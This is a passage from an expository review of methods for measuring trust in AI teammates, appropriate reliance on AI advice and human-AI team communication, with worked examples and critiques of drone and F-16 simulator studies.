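Suppose a pilot rates her trust in the scores at 4 after a mission. Her trust may have been 4 throughout, or it may have been 6 until the scores failed and 2 afterwards. A questionnaire at the end can't distinguish these cases, and her answer may depend more on the last few minutes than on the rest of the mission. Crowell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own data, because the soldiers answered questions about trust only after scenarios that lasted about an hour and usually contained three missions.

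The delay also makes it hard to compare trust with behaviour. If a pilot rejects a score in the fourth minute and fills in a questionnaire in the sixteenth, a mismatch may only mean that her trust changed in between.

Stopping the mission for 12 questions would interrupt the work and might change how people treat the AI afterwards. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* therefore offers a short form with three statements, covering whether people are confident in the AI, find it reliable and can trust it. In two further experiments, with about 180 people each, the short form distinguished better from worse AI much as the full checklist did. People answered the three statements so consistently (0.97, where 1 is the maximum) that they were almost answering the same question three times, which supports asking a single question when time is short.

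### A rating entered during the mission

In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) tested a single trust rating that people could change at any moment. Twenty-eight people used drones to find survivors of a simulated tornado in Houston and bring them water, food or medical supplies. Five had experience as drone pilots or sensor operators. Each person completed four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight.

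During the missions, the system suggested routes for the drones. Good suggestions took a drone with supplies to survivors who needed them, while poor ones might take it outside the search area or through smoke that could damage it. The system switched between good and poor suggestions every three minutes without announcement. Participants could view a suggested route before deciding, or they could accept or reject a whole set of suggestions unread.

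Participants rated their trust in the suggestions from 1 to 5. One key raised the rating by a point, another lowered it, and a third confirmed it. A prompt flashed 30 seconds after each rating, and if a participant didn't respond within another minute, a researcher reminded them aloud. Since each rating stood until the participant changed it, Hartzler and colleagues could match every decision with the trust rating the participant last reported.

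The system presented 841 sets of suggestions. Participants verified 81.1% of them, meaning they looked at a route before deciding. They ignored 4.4% and decided on most of the rest without looking, rejecting 96 sets and accepting 23. As Hartzler and colleagues had predicted, participants were more likely to accept suggestions without looking when their latest trust rating was high. The relationship was statistically significant but modest, and a few participants could have produced much of it, since there were only 23 such acceptances.

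Participants may have checked the AI's work so often because it took little effort. When checking takes one click, trusting and suspicious people will both do it, so their behaviour will look the same. Hartzler and colleagues also attribute the frequent checking to low workload. They suggest that trust measures work best when every choice involves a trade-off, so that checking the AI's work means neglecting something else.

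The ratings had no meaningful relationship with how well the missions went. Participants found 87% of the survivors on average, which left little room for trust to make a difference. The "good" suggestions were also flawed, because the system calculated each route from the drone's position at that moment and did not update it. A participant who waited before accepting a suggestion sent the drone back to where it had been. In the opening minutes of a mission, people who saw good suggestions gave them an average rating of only 2.98, which may have been fair.

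Hartzler and colleagues conclude that people can enter such a rating with minimal disruption. Their evidence is weak because participants often ignored the prompts until a researcher spoke to them, and no comparison group flew the missions without the rating.

### The rating in an F-16 simulator

Scielzo and Lin moved the five-point rating to the tablet in their F-16 simulator, where it blinked if the participant had not used it for 45 seconds. Half of their 28 participants were military pilots averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and the other half had little or no flying experience. Everyone flew four missions with five contacts each. In two, some fishing boats turned hostile and the participant had to steer around them.

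Trust followed the accuracy of the scores much more closely than it had in the rescue missions. The average rating was 3.82 in missions that Scielzo and Lin classed as having good recommendations and 2.37 in those with bad ones. The ratings also correlated at 0.59 with the merged score from Schaefer's questionnaire, which participants filled in after each mission.

This is probably partly because the tablet told participants after each decision whether the contact had been a real target or a decoy. In the rescue missions, people had to judge the suggestions for themselves, and only 15 of the 28 reported noticing that the quality varied. Scielzo and Lin also gave more weight to ratings that participants entered soon after the tablet gave this feedback, when the AI's success or failure was freshest in their minds.

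It is hard to say exactly how good the "good" missions were, because Scielzo and Lin describe two of the four missions inconsistently.

| Mission | Hostile boats | Scores, according to their table | Scores, according to their text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | first three wrong, last two right | first three wrong, last two right |
| 2 | yes | all right | all right |
| 3 | no | all wrong | first three right, last two wrong |
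| 4 | no | first two right, last three wrong | all wrong |

They counted missions 2 and 3 as good and missions 1 and 4 as bad. The table most likely has missions 3 and 4 the wrong way round. If it were correct, one of the good missions would have had no correct scores, yet participants would have trusted it far more than mission 4. Even with those two swapped, it is unclear whether the mission that started well had two correct scores or three. The averages of 3.82 and 2.37 therefore probably compare missions in which seven or eight of ten scores were right with missions in which two of ten were.

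The statistical analysis also seems to treat missions flown by the same person as if they came from different people. Twenty-eight people flying four missions produce at most 112 mission averages. For the comparison of good and bad missions, Scielzo and Lin report 1 and 84 degrees of freedom, which is what 86 averages would give if each came from a different person. A standard comparison of each person's good and bad missions would have 1 and 27. They don't explain what happened to the other 26 averages. The gap between 3.82 and 2.37 is so wide that it would probably still be statistically significant in a better analysis. The correlations deserve more caution, since repeated missions by the same people make the sample look larger than it is.

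The 0.59 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it pools good and bad missions, and both measures of trust were likely to be higher after good ones. Two measures can rise and fall together in this way even if they differ on which of two pilots trusts the AI more.

Scielzo and Lin found a correlation of 0.41 between Schaefer's trust questionnaire and the share of contacts that participants classified correctly. The in-mission trust rating had no significant relationship with that share or with the share of recommendations participants followed, although the paper's discussion says both trust measures were related to performance. The questionnaire result doesn't show that trust improves performance. If the system's scores were accurate, they would produce the correlation by themselves, because they would help people classify contacts and also give them a reason to trust the system.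 Testing whether trust improves performance would require comparing people who differ in trust but receive equally accurate scores.

CAE USA, a training and simulation company, funded the study and employs both of its authors. It also employed four of the rescue study's five authors. The paper ends by recommending the rating to other researchers. Although this doesn't make the findings wrong, the evidence for the rating comes from people who developed it.

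### First impressions

Both studies suggest that people judge an AI by its performance at the start of a mission. In the rescue missions, participants rejected an average of 2.68 good suggestions when the first three minutes had contained poor ones, compared with 2.05 when the mission had begun with good ones. After poor early suggestions, they were also less likely to accept good ones later on.

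Another explanation is timing. Good suggestions appeared in the second and fourth quarters of missions that began with poor suggestions, and in the first and third quarters of missions that began with good ones. Participants had to find survivors before they could deliver anything, so their tasks changed during a mission. They may have turned down more good suggestions in the later periods because they were in the middle of a delivery.

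In the F-16 simulator, trust was higher in the mission that started with correct scores than in the one that started with wrong scores. Scielzo and Lin conclude that the early scores anchored people's trust and that the later change in accuracy had no significant effect on it. But they compared averages for whole missions. A pilot whose rating fell from 5 to 2 after the third contact could still have a fairly high average, because many of her ratings would come from before the drop. The missions also differed in that only the one that started with wrong scores had hostile boats.

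Comparing each person's ratings just before and just after the change would settle the question. Scielzo and Lin do not report this comparison, although they collected the data for it and detecting such changes is the main reason to ask for ratings during a mission.

### Gaze, heart rate, skin and brain signals

Sensors could in principle record trust continuously without asking the pilot anything. Gaze is the most intuitive measure, because someone who trusts a machine has less reason to watch it. Crowell and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting operators look less often at a system they trust. According to Scielzo and Lin, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme assessed pilots' trust from their eye movements and their use of an AI pilot's interface. Scielzo and Lin mention the programme to show that such measurement is important, but do not describe its results.

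They also describe a 2024 study by Gibbs and colleagues, who used the trust ratings from the rescue missions to train a model that estimates trust from gaze. Scielzo and Lin call the model preliminary but accurate. Such a model learns to predict the ratings people would give on the five-point scale, so it can save the evaluator from asking for them, but it also learns any errors in the ratings used to train it.

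Skin conductance is a measure of arousal, because people sweat more when they are aroused and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. Crowell and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who gave unreliable robots low trust ratings also had high skin conductance. Neither of the two drone studies provides further evidence. Hartzler and colleagues recorded skin conductance but left it out of their analysis, and Scielzo and Lin lost their data, partly because the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wristband's wireless connection.

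Only the pilots' heart data remained. Scielzo and Lin compared heart rate in the 30 seconds before and after each report about a contact with heart rate during the rest of the mission. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation. It is also hard to connect with trust, because the minute around a report includes the pilot's decision about the contact and the news of whether she got it right. Either could affect her heart rate, whatever she thought of the scores.

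Crowell and colleagues, at the US Army's research laboratory, searched much more widely, checking about 300 measures of soldiers' bodies and behaviour for any that varied with trust. The data came from seven soldiers who spent two weeks in a simulator, controlling one crewed armoured vehicle and two robotic ones. The laboratory had run the exercise to test software aids and crew sizes.

Soldiers' trust in the automation and their trust in their crewmates were associated with opposite body signals. When soldiers reported more trust in the automation, they breathed faster and had lower heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which tends to fall under stress. When they reported more trust in their crewmates, they had higher heart rate variability and breathed more slowly, though this breathing result fell just short of statistical significance.

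Crowell and colleagues write that heart rate was lower when soldiers trusted their crewmates more, but their table shows a correlation of 0.04, which is practically none. A second table, on how well the crew cooperated, contains exactly the same figures as the first, probably because of a copying error.

A separate analysis covered 287 measures, 267 of them from scalp sensors that record the brain's electrical activity. Testing each measure against all 12 checklist statements takes 3,444 tests. About 170 of these would appear significant by chance at the usual threshold, so Crowell and colleagues used a much stricter one. Four of the statements still had significant correlations, with a typical strength of 0.64. For example, soldiers who were more wary of the system had weaker alpha waves, a slow brain rhythm, at the back of the head. No single measure in this analysis was related to trust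 in crewmates.

A stricter threshold does not solve the problem of having only seven soldiers. If one soldier happens to have unusually strong alpha waves and habitually gives low ratings for wariness, the analysis counts that same coincidence as new evidence after every scenario. One model separated high from low wariness perfectly, which Crowell and colleagues attribute to unbalanced data and possible overfitting.

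They also tested whether two soldiers' pupils widened and narrowed together. The correlation averaged 0.25 for pairs operating the same vehicle and 0.14 for other pairs, and it was slightly higher for pairs who reported more cohesion and cooperation. But pupils respond to light as well as mental effort, and two people operating one vehicle see similar scenes and face the same events. Their pupils would probably change size together even if they distrusted each other.

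### How workload can look like a change in trust

Heart rate, skin response and pupil size all change when a person works harder, becomes alarmed or gets tired. This is a particular problem for research on trust because an AI that fails usually makes more work for its user. When the scores on the tablet are wrong, the pilot has to open the individual drones' readings and compare them. The extra work may raise her pulse as her trust falls. If the scores stay accurate but several boats turn hostile, her pulse may also rise while her trust does not change.

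Crowell and colleagues found that soldiers whose pupils varied more in size tended to rate the automation as more dependable. Earlier research had linked such variation to fatigue and boredom, so the researchers suggest that the aids may have left the soldiers with too little to do. On this account, the variation reflected boredom, and trust was high because the software was doing the work.

Crowell and colleagues also tried to predict trust directly from workload, using a model that estimates workload from the sound of a person's voice. The predictions were off by 28% on average. It is hard to tell whether the voice helped at all without knowing the error from guessing the average trust score every time. They say they can't confirm a relationship.

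To separate trust from workload, a study should vary the AI's accuracy and the person's workload independently. Some missions should combine an accurate AI with heavy work, and others an inaccurate AI with light work. A signal of trust ought to change with the AI's accuracy whether or not the person is busy, and stay the same when only the workload changes. Both drone studies varied accuracy and workload, but neither reports this test for any body signal.

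Hartzler and colleagues found that their five-point rating was no different with eight drones than with four. This is mildly encouraging, but doubling the drones raised participants' reported effort only from 51 to 57 on a 100-point scale, so the rating has not yet been tested under a real increase in workload. Scielzo and Lin suspect that the hostile boats in their study were not demanding enough either.

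For now, body signals are easier to justify as measures of workload than of trust. Hartzler and colleagues set up their eye tracker to measure workload, using software that estimates it from the pupils. When workload is recorded, an evaluator who sees a pilot's trust rating drop can check whether the pilot was also working harder at that moment and whether the AI had made a mistake.

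## Measuring whether people rely on the AI when they should

An evaluator compares each decision in the mission log with the ground truth to find out whether the pilot accepted the AI's correct scores and rejected its wrong ones. The pilot's trust rating and heart rate do not show this.

### The four outcomes

An AI's output is either right or wrong, and the person either accepts or rejects it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, build their analysis on the four outcomes that result. Accepting a right output and rejecting a wrong one are appropriate reliance. The other two outcomes are errors, and each has its own rate:

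- Overreliance rate = wrong outputs the person accepts ÷ all wrong outputs
- Underreliance rate = right outputs the person rejects ÷ all right outputs

Suppose two operators each see an AI call the same 100 contacts targets or decoys, and 80 of the calls are right.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right calls accepted, out of 80 | 75 | 68 |
| Wrong calls accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 17 |
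| Agreement rate | 85% | 85% |
| Overreliance rate | 50% | 85% |
| Underreliance rate | 6% | 15% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 85% | 71% |

Both operators accept 85 calls, so they have the same agreement rate, even though A relies on the AI better than B does. B accepts 85% of the right calls and 85% of the wrong ones, as expected if she rejected calls at random. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong call produces the right one. A therefore makes 75 + 10 = 85 correct decisions and B makes 68 + 3 = 71, while the AI alone makes 80. An operator who accepts 85 of these calls could get anywhere from 65% of decisions right, if she accepts every wrong call, to 95%, if she accepts every right one.

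Schoeffer and colleagues' definitions also show when a person improves on the AI. Final accuracy is the share of all calls that are either right and accepted or wrong and rejected. The AI's own accuracy is the share that are right, whether accepted or rejected. Final accuracy minus the AI's accuracy is therefore the share of wrong calls rejected minus the share of right calls rejected, both out of all calls. A rejects 10 wrong calls and 5 right ones, so she adds 5 points to the AI's accuracy. B rejects 3 wrong calls and 12 right ones, so B lowers it by 9 points. A person can accept half of the AI's mistakes, as A does, and still make the team more accurate than the AI alone.

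Final accuracy can also be misleading. If B accepted every call, her accuracy would rise from 71% to 80%, even though she would be no better at spotting mistakes.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well a person distinguishes right calls from wrong ones. It comes from signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise. The calculation converts two acceptance rates into positions on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre (z), and takes the difference:

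d′ = z(share of right calls accepted) − z(share of wrong calls accepted)

A accepts 93.75% of the AI's right calls and 50% of its wrong ones. On a normal distribution, these rates correspond to 1.53 and 0 standard deviations above the mean, so her d′ is the difference, 1.53. B accepts right and wrong calls at the same rate, so her d′ is 0.

A person with a good d′ can still make poor decisions. Suppose A became much warier and accepted only 48 of the AI's right calls and 2 of its wrong ones. Her d′ would still be 1.53, but her final accuracy would fall to 66% because she would reject 32 right calls. An evaluator needs to know both how well a person tells right calls from wrong ones and how readily she accepts the AI's calls overall.

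The overreliance rate also needs more data than it seems to, because only the AI's mistakes count towards it. With 20 wrong calls, A's measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 27% to 73%. In an F-16 mission with five contacts and two wrong scores, a pilot's overreliance can only be 0, 50 or 100%. (A rate of 0 or 100% also makes d′ infinite unless the evaluator adjusts the counts slightly.)

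### Accepting more without choosing better

Experiments on how to present AI advice often find that the presentation changes how often people accept the advice, but not how well they tell correct advice from incorrect advice. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty score. The others saw a score for the whole answer, for each step of the model's reasoning, or for each word.

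People who saw the word-by-word scores agreed with the model 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for people who didn't. Their agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the model was right, and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong. (The paper's table shows a larger rise for wrong answers, from 47.2% to 58.3%.) Since half the answers were wrong, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not change significantly. If the model had been right 80% of the time, the same change in behaviour would have raised accuracy by about 3 points. So the effect of an intervention on accuracy depends partly on the error rate the experimenter chooses for the AI.

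*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that the share of advice participants handled appropriately rose when they also received explanations, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations made no measurable difference to how well people told right advice from wrong, and the paper warns against reading the overall gain as an improvement in that ability. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

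Interventions that make people more cautious can also make them rely less on the AI when it is right. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment that tested three interventions against overreliance on language models. Each reduced overreliance in some versions of the experiment, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, and some participants became more confident after relying on the model inappropriately. In another experiment in the review, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies were associated with less overreliance. This makes sense for inconsistencies, since they are evidence about the particular answer the user is judging.

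### Asking for a decision before the advice

When operator A accepts a correct recommendation from the AI, she may have followed the AI or reached the same conclusion herself. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that an evaluator can't infer reliance when the person's own decision and the advice agree. If the log contains only final decisions, the evaluator can't identify those cases.

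Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, solve this with the judge-advisor system, a procedure from research on human advisers. The participant is the judge and the AI is the adviser. The participant first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice, and then keeps or changes her answer.

Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differ, and calculate two ratios from them:

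- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = times she switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ all cases in which she was wrong at first and the AI was right
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = times she keeps a right answer against the AI's wrong one ÷ all cases in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong

Operators with the same four outcomes can still have different ratios. Suppose operators C and D, like A, each accept 75 of the AI's 80 right calls and 10 of its 20 wrong ones. Without the AI, each would get 70 of the 100 contacts right.

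| | Operator C | Operator D |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, AI right | 20 | 30 |
| ...and switches to the AI's answer | 15 | 25 |
| Right at first, AI wrong | 10 | 20 |
| ...and keeps her own answer | 10 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| RAIR | 75% | 83% |
| RSR | 100% | 50% |
| Overreliance rate | 50% | 50% |
| Final accuracy | 85% | 85% |

C never gives up a right answer because of the AI. She accepts ten of its wrong calls, but she would have got all ten wrong anyway. D gives up ten right answers because the AI contradicted her. Schemmer and colleagues consider this difference ethically important, since in D's case the AI caused the errors. It also matters for training, because D needs to learn when to keep her own answer, while C needs to get better at recognising contacts.

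The ratios give this detail but leave out most of the data. C's RSR, for example, depends on only 10 of 100 contacts. The ratios also exclude cases where the person and the AI are both wrong at first and the person then finds the right answer. This can't happen with only two options, but it can when a team chooses between several routes, and it may be the kind of cooperation an evaluator most wants to see.

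A low ratio isn't necessarily a fault, either. Schemmer and colleagues cite an earlier example in which automation is right 99% of the time and the person 50%. If nothing indicates which outputs are wrong, she should accept them all, and her RSR will be 0%. They therefore restrict their measure to tasks in which a significant share of the AI's errors follow a pattern that a person could learn.

### Relying at the wrong rate, or on the wrong cases

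*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in the usual definitions. If a team does worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on the AI too little. Yet most errors in such experiments come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much. Both are true of Operator B, who would gain 9 points by accepting every call the AI makes, even though 17 of her 29 errors are wrong calls that she accepted.

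Guo and colleagues separate how often a person sides with the AI from whether she does so in the right cases. They define her reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her first answer. They compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always picks the answer with the better expected outcome.

In a hypothetical example, an operator and an AI disagree about 40 contacts, 20 in clear conditions and 20 under jamming. The AI is right about 18 of the clear contacts and 5 of the jammed ones, and the operator is right about the rest. In her final decisions, she sides with the AI on 24 of the 40 contacts, a reliance level of 60%, and gets 27 of the 40 right.

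| Quantity | How the choice is made | Right, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline (R₀) | Always the AI, the better of the two | 23 |
| Observed performance (B) | As the operator actually chose | 27 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark (Rᵐ) | The best possible choice of 24 contacts on which to follow the AI | 31 |
| Rational benchmark (R) | The AI in clear conditions, the operator under jamming | 33 |

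The mis-reliant benchmark is the highest score that anyone could expect at the operator's own reliance level. With 24 acceptances, the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on all 20 clear contacts, getting 18 right, and on 4 jammed ones, getting about 1 right. She would rely on herself for the other 16 and get about 12 right. The two losses are then:

- Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀) = (33 − 31) ÷ 10 = 20%
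- Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀) = (31 − 27) ÷ 10 = 40%

The denominator is the most the pair could gain over the better of its two members. This operator achieves 40% of that gain. She loses 20% of it because she sides with the AI too often and 40% because she sides with it in the wrong cases. Telling her to trust the AI less would address only the 20% loss.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed data from Bansal and colleagues, who had people answer law school admission test questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did side with the AI too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

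The method can also show that an experiment was unsuitable from the start. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker with access to its advice would have gained little by also consulting the participants. In such an experiment, we can learn almost nothing about how well participants used the AI's advice from their failure to beat it.

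The hardest part of the calculation is estimating the ideal decision-maker's score. If every case is unique, as hotel reviews are, the data contain no similar cases from which to learn how often the AI is right. For their main figures, Guo and colleagues assume the ideal decision-maker can tell from each case which answer is correct. This overstates what is possible, so some of the discrimination loss may come from errors nobody could have recognised. The researchers report that their conclusions held under a more conservative estimate that groups similar cases, but grouping requires a lot of data. Their illustrative experiment has 200 people making 20 decisions each, 4,000 in all, whereas the F-16 experiment's 28 participants faced 560 contacts.

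### What researchers actually report

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, selected from 729 search results. It groups the studies into three views of what to count. Ten took the traditional view, which compares only the advice and the final decision. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the appropriateness view. Two took the dominance view, which measures whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental.

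| First decision | AI | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial underreliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial overreliance |
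| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental overreliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | not counted | detrimental underreliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |

Inconsistent terms can mislead anyone comparing studies. A person who drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one shows appropriate reliance in the traditional view but "beneficial overreliance" in the dominance view. The same term can also refer to different calculations. The review's appendix defines overreliance as the number of right first decisions that a person changes to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by the number of all initial disagreements. By that formula, operator C's overreliance is 0% and operator D's is 20%, although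 both accept half of the AI's wrong calls.

Of the 22 studies, 16 measured the accuracy of final decisions, which was the most common measure. Thirteen reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right. Nor does weight of advice, which is used for numerical estimates. It is the distance a person moves towards the AI's estimate, divided by the distance between her first estimate and the AI's. If she first thinks there are 40 vehicles in a convoy, the AI says 60 and she settles on 55, the weight is 0.75, whatever the true number is.

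Raees and Papangelis argue that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. A person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with her. Twenty of the studies they reviewed also collected ratings, such as trust, confidence or usefulness, but the review does not pool these to calculate how strongly trust and appropriate reliance are related. They support their claim with reasoning and findings from earlier work instead.

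People's ratings of their own reliance on an AI seem to partly reflect how much they rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation between people. But Operators A and B follow advice equally often, so even a rating that perfectly predicted how often people follow advice couldn't be used to distinguish them.

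The 22 studies also tested conditions very different from those in a cockpit. Twenty recruited laypeople, mostly online workers, for tasks such as classifying birds or predicting whether a borrower would repay a loan. Twenty used a procedure with at least two stages, in which participants had to stop and record their own answer before seeing the AI's.

### Reliance during a mission

In the F-16 simulator, the score is already on the tablet when the pilot looks at a contact, so an evaluator cannot record what she would have decided without it. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions are like this, so they base their framework on the four outcomes. An evaluator could hide the scores until the pilot had classified each contact, but this would take up mission time and might change her behaviour, since people can become attached to their first answer.

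It is unclear how much deciding once before seeing the AI's prediction changes a person's final decision. Fogliato and colleagues had people predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction alongside the case, while others made their own prediction first. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the study and think this conclusion needs another look, because the best achievable scores differed between the two groups.

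Two less intrusive options are to ask pilots for first decisions on a few randomly chosen contacts and to have comparable pilots fly the same mission without scores. The second shows how accurate pilots are without the AI, but not whether a particular pilot changed her mind about a contact.

The four outcomes also don't show whether the pilot checked a score or accepted it unchecked. Villavicencio and colleagues measured checking separately by logging whether participants clicked links or searched the web. People who saw an uncertainty score for each reasoning step opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no scores, and they also searched less. Yet they agreed with the model about as often, so their final answers alone wouldn't have shown the difference in checking.

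Checking takes time, so accepting a wrong score unchecked can be a sensible decision. Suppose a score is right 90% of the time, a check takes one minute and always finds an error, and an undetected error hurts the team as much as a five-minute delay. A check then takes 60 seconds and saves an average of 30, a tenth of five minutes. The pilot should skip it, even though she will then accept every wrong score and have an overreliance rate of 100%. Checking scores to lower that rate would make the mission go worse.

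Some errors are also more serious than others. Attacking a decoy wastes a missile, while leaving a real missile battery alone may lead to the loss of an aircraft. Suppose a wasted missile counts as 1 penalty point and a missed battery as 10. If all 29 of operator B's errors are wasted missiles, she gets 29 points. If 5 of operator A's 15 errors are missed batteries, she gets 10 + 50 = 60, so B has done better despite her lower accuracy. Guo and colleagues' method can handle this because it measures performance in payoffs, so the evaluator only has to enter the penalty for each error. But the evaluator should set the penalties before the exercise, since setting them afterwards would let the evaluator decide which operator does better.

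*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that a language model's answer may be partly correct or a matter of opinion. If an AI teammate proposes a route whose first leg is safe and whose second crosses a defended valley, a pilot who flies the first leg and then turns away has accepted part of the route and rejected the rest. The evaluator can score each leg separately if the ground truth records whether each one is safe.

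Finally, people sometimes have to commit to an AI's work before they can see it. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) studied such choices in an online game in which a person and a robot search a building for ten rounds. Each gold star adds 100 points and each red circle subtracts 100. After each round, the player decides whether to add the robot's map and targets to the team's results or discard them, without having seen either. She can search those areas herself later only if she discards the robot's work. The game then reveals what the robot had found.

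In one version the robot lost points in every round, 1,400 in total, and in another it gained points in every round, 1,700 in total. From the third round on, some players also received messages from the robot. The failing robot apologised and promised to do better, and the number of players who accepted its work rose from 10 to 18. The successful robot warned that it would be inaccurate in the next round, and the number fell from 23 to 13. Both kinds of message moved players away from the better choice. The effect lasted about two rounds, after which players seemed to ignore the messages. The results are preliminary, and Perkins and colleagues report neither the size of each group nor a statistical test.

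A player who decides blind has no information about that round, so an evaluator can't measure how well she distinguishes good maps from bad ones. She can only judge how good the robot's work usually is, which makes blind choices a fairly direct sign of what people expect from an AI. The evaluator should score these choices against the odds the player could have known. Accepting a map from a robot that has gained points in nine rounds is a good decision even if the tenth round goes badly.

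## Measuring communication between people and AI teammates

Teammates make recommendations for one another to accept or reject, and they also report where they are, what they have seen and what they plan to do next. An evaluator has to analyse their messages to find out whether they do this well.

Much of this research uses a simulated drone that Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, describe in detail. Teams of three use the drone to photograph targets on 40-minute missions, and communicate by text chat. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each point. The pilot flies the drone, and the photographer sets the camera and takes the pictures.

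A good photo requires three exchanges in a fixed order. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target (information), the pilot and photographer agree on an altitude and airspeed (negotiation), and the photographer tells the other two whether the photo was good (feedback).

### What a message log can show

The simplest measure of communication is the number of messages or words exchanged. A sudden drop may mean that someone is overloaded or has stopped taking part. But a count doesn't distinguish a useful warning from an idle remark.

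Measuring content means sorting messages by what they do. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, a 2026 paper on all-AI teams, sorts them into questions, disagreements, suggestions and acknowledgements. It points out that two teams can get the same overall communication score when one mostly disagrees and the other mostly makes suggestions. Content takes more work to measure, and people may not agree on how to code it. In the drone simulation, two experimenters coded messages and rated how well each team had coordinated. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.77 for the coding and 0.36 for the ratings.

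Timing matters because information can be correct but arrive too late. Cooke and colleagues calculate a coordination score for each target:

Coordination score = time from information to feedback ÷ time from negotiation to feedback

Suppose the navigator sends the information in minute 10, the other two negotiate in minute 12, and feedback follows in minute 13. The score is the 3 minutes from information to feedback divided by the 1 minute from negotiation to feedback, which is 3. If they negotiate in minute 10 and the information arrives in minute 12, with feedback still in minute 13, the score is 1 ÷ 3, or about 0.33. A score below 1 means that the team negotiated before it had the information. The score doesn't measure speed, since a team that took twice as long over every step would get the same score.

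Finally, an evaluator can look at who communicates with whom and in what order. *Integrating Virtual Reality and Large Language Models for Team-Based Non-Technical Skills Training* (2026) used a language model to turn transcripts of simulated surgery into networks of speakers and listeners. Such a network can show that all information passes through one person, which is efficient only while that person isn't busy, but it can't show whether the information was correct.

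### Pushing and pulling information

Teammates push information when they send it unasked and pull it when they request it. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) count status updates, suggestions and plans as pushes, and questions about others' status and repeated requests as pulls. Dividing pushes by pulls gives the anticipation ratio. A team with 24 pushes and 8 pulls has a ratio of 3.

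People who know what their teammates need are expected to send it before anyone asks, which raises the ratio of information sent to information requested. In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, in which a person posed as the AI pilot, this ratio rose between the first mission and the fifth, as one would expect if the teams were learning to work together.

A high ratio isn't always good. A photographer who doesn't know the drone's altitude should ask for it, even though asking lowers the ratio. Useless pushes raise it. If an AI pilot reported its position every minute of a 40-minute mission, the team above would have 64 pushes to 8 pulls and a ratio of 8, even if everyone could already see the position on a screen. The ratio also doesn't show how much the team communicated, because 3 pushes and 1 pull give the same ratio as 24 pushes and 8 pulls.

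Teams that make more suggestions can still perform worse. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) summarises an experiment with 20 teams, all of which had human pilots. The researchers told the navigator and photographer in half of the teams that their pilot was synthetic. Those teams made more suggestions, liked the pilot more and reported less workload, but they also planned less and took longer at the targets or missed more photos.

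### Entropy and recurrence

Entropy measures how varied a team's communication is. To calculate it, an evaluator counts how often each kind of event occurs, converts the counts to proportions (p), and applies this formula:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

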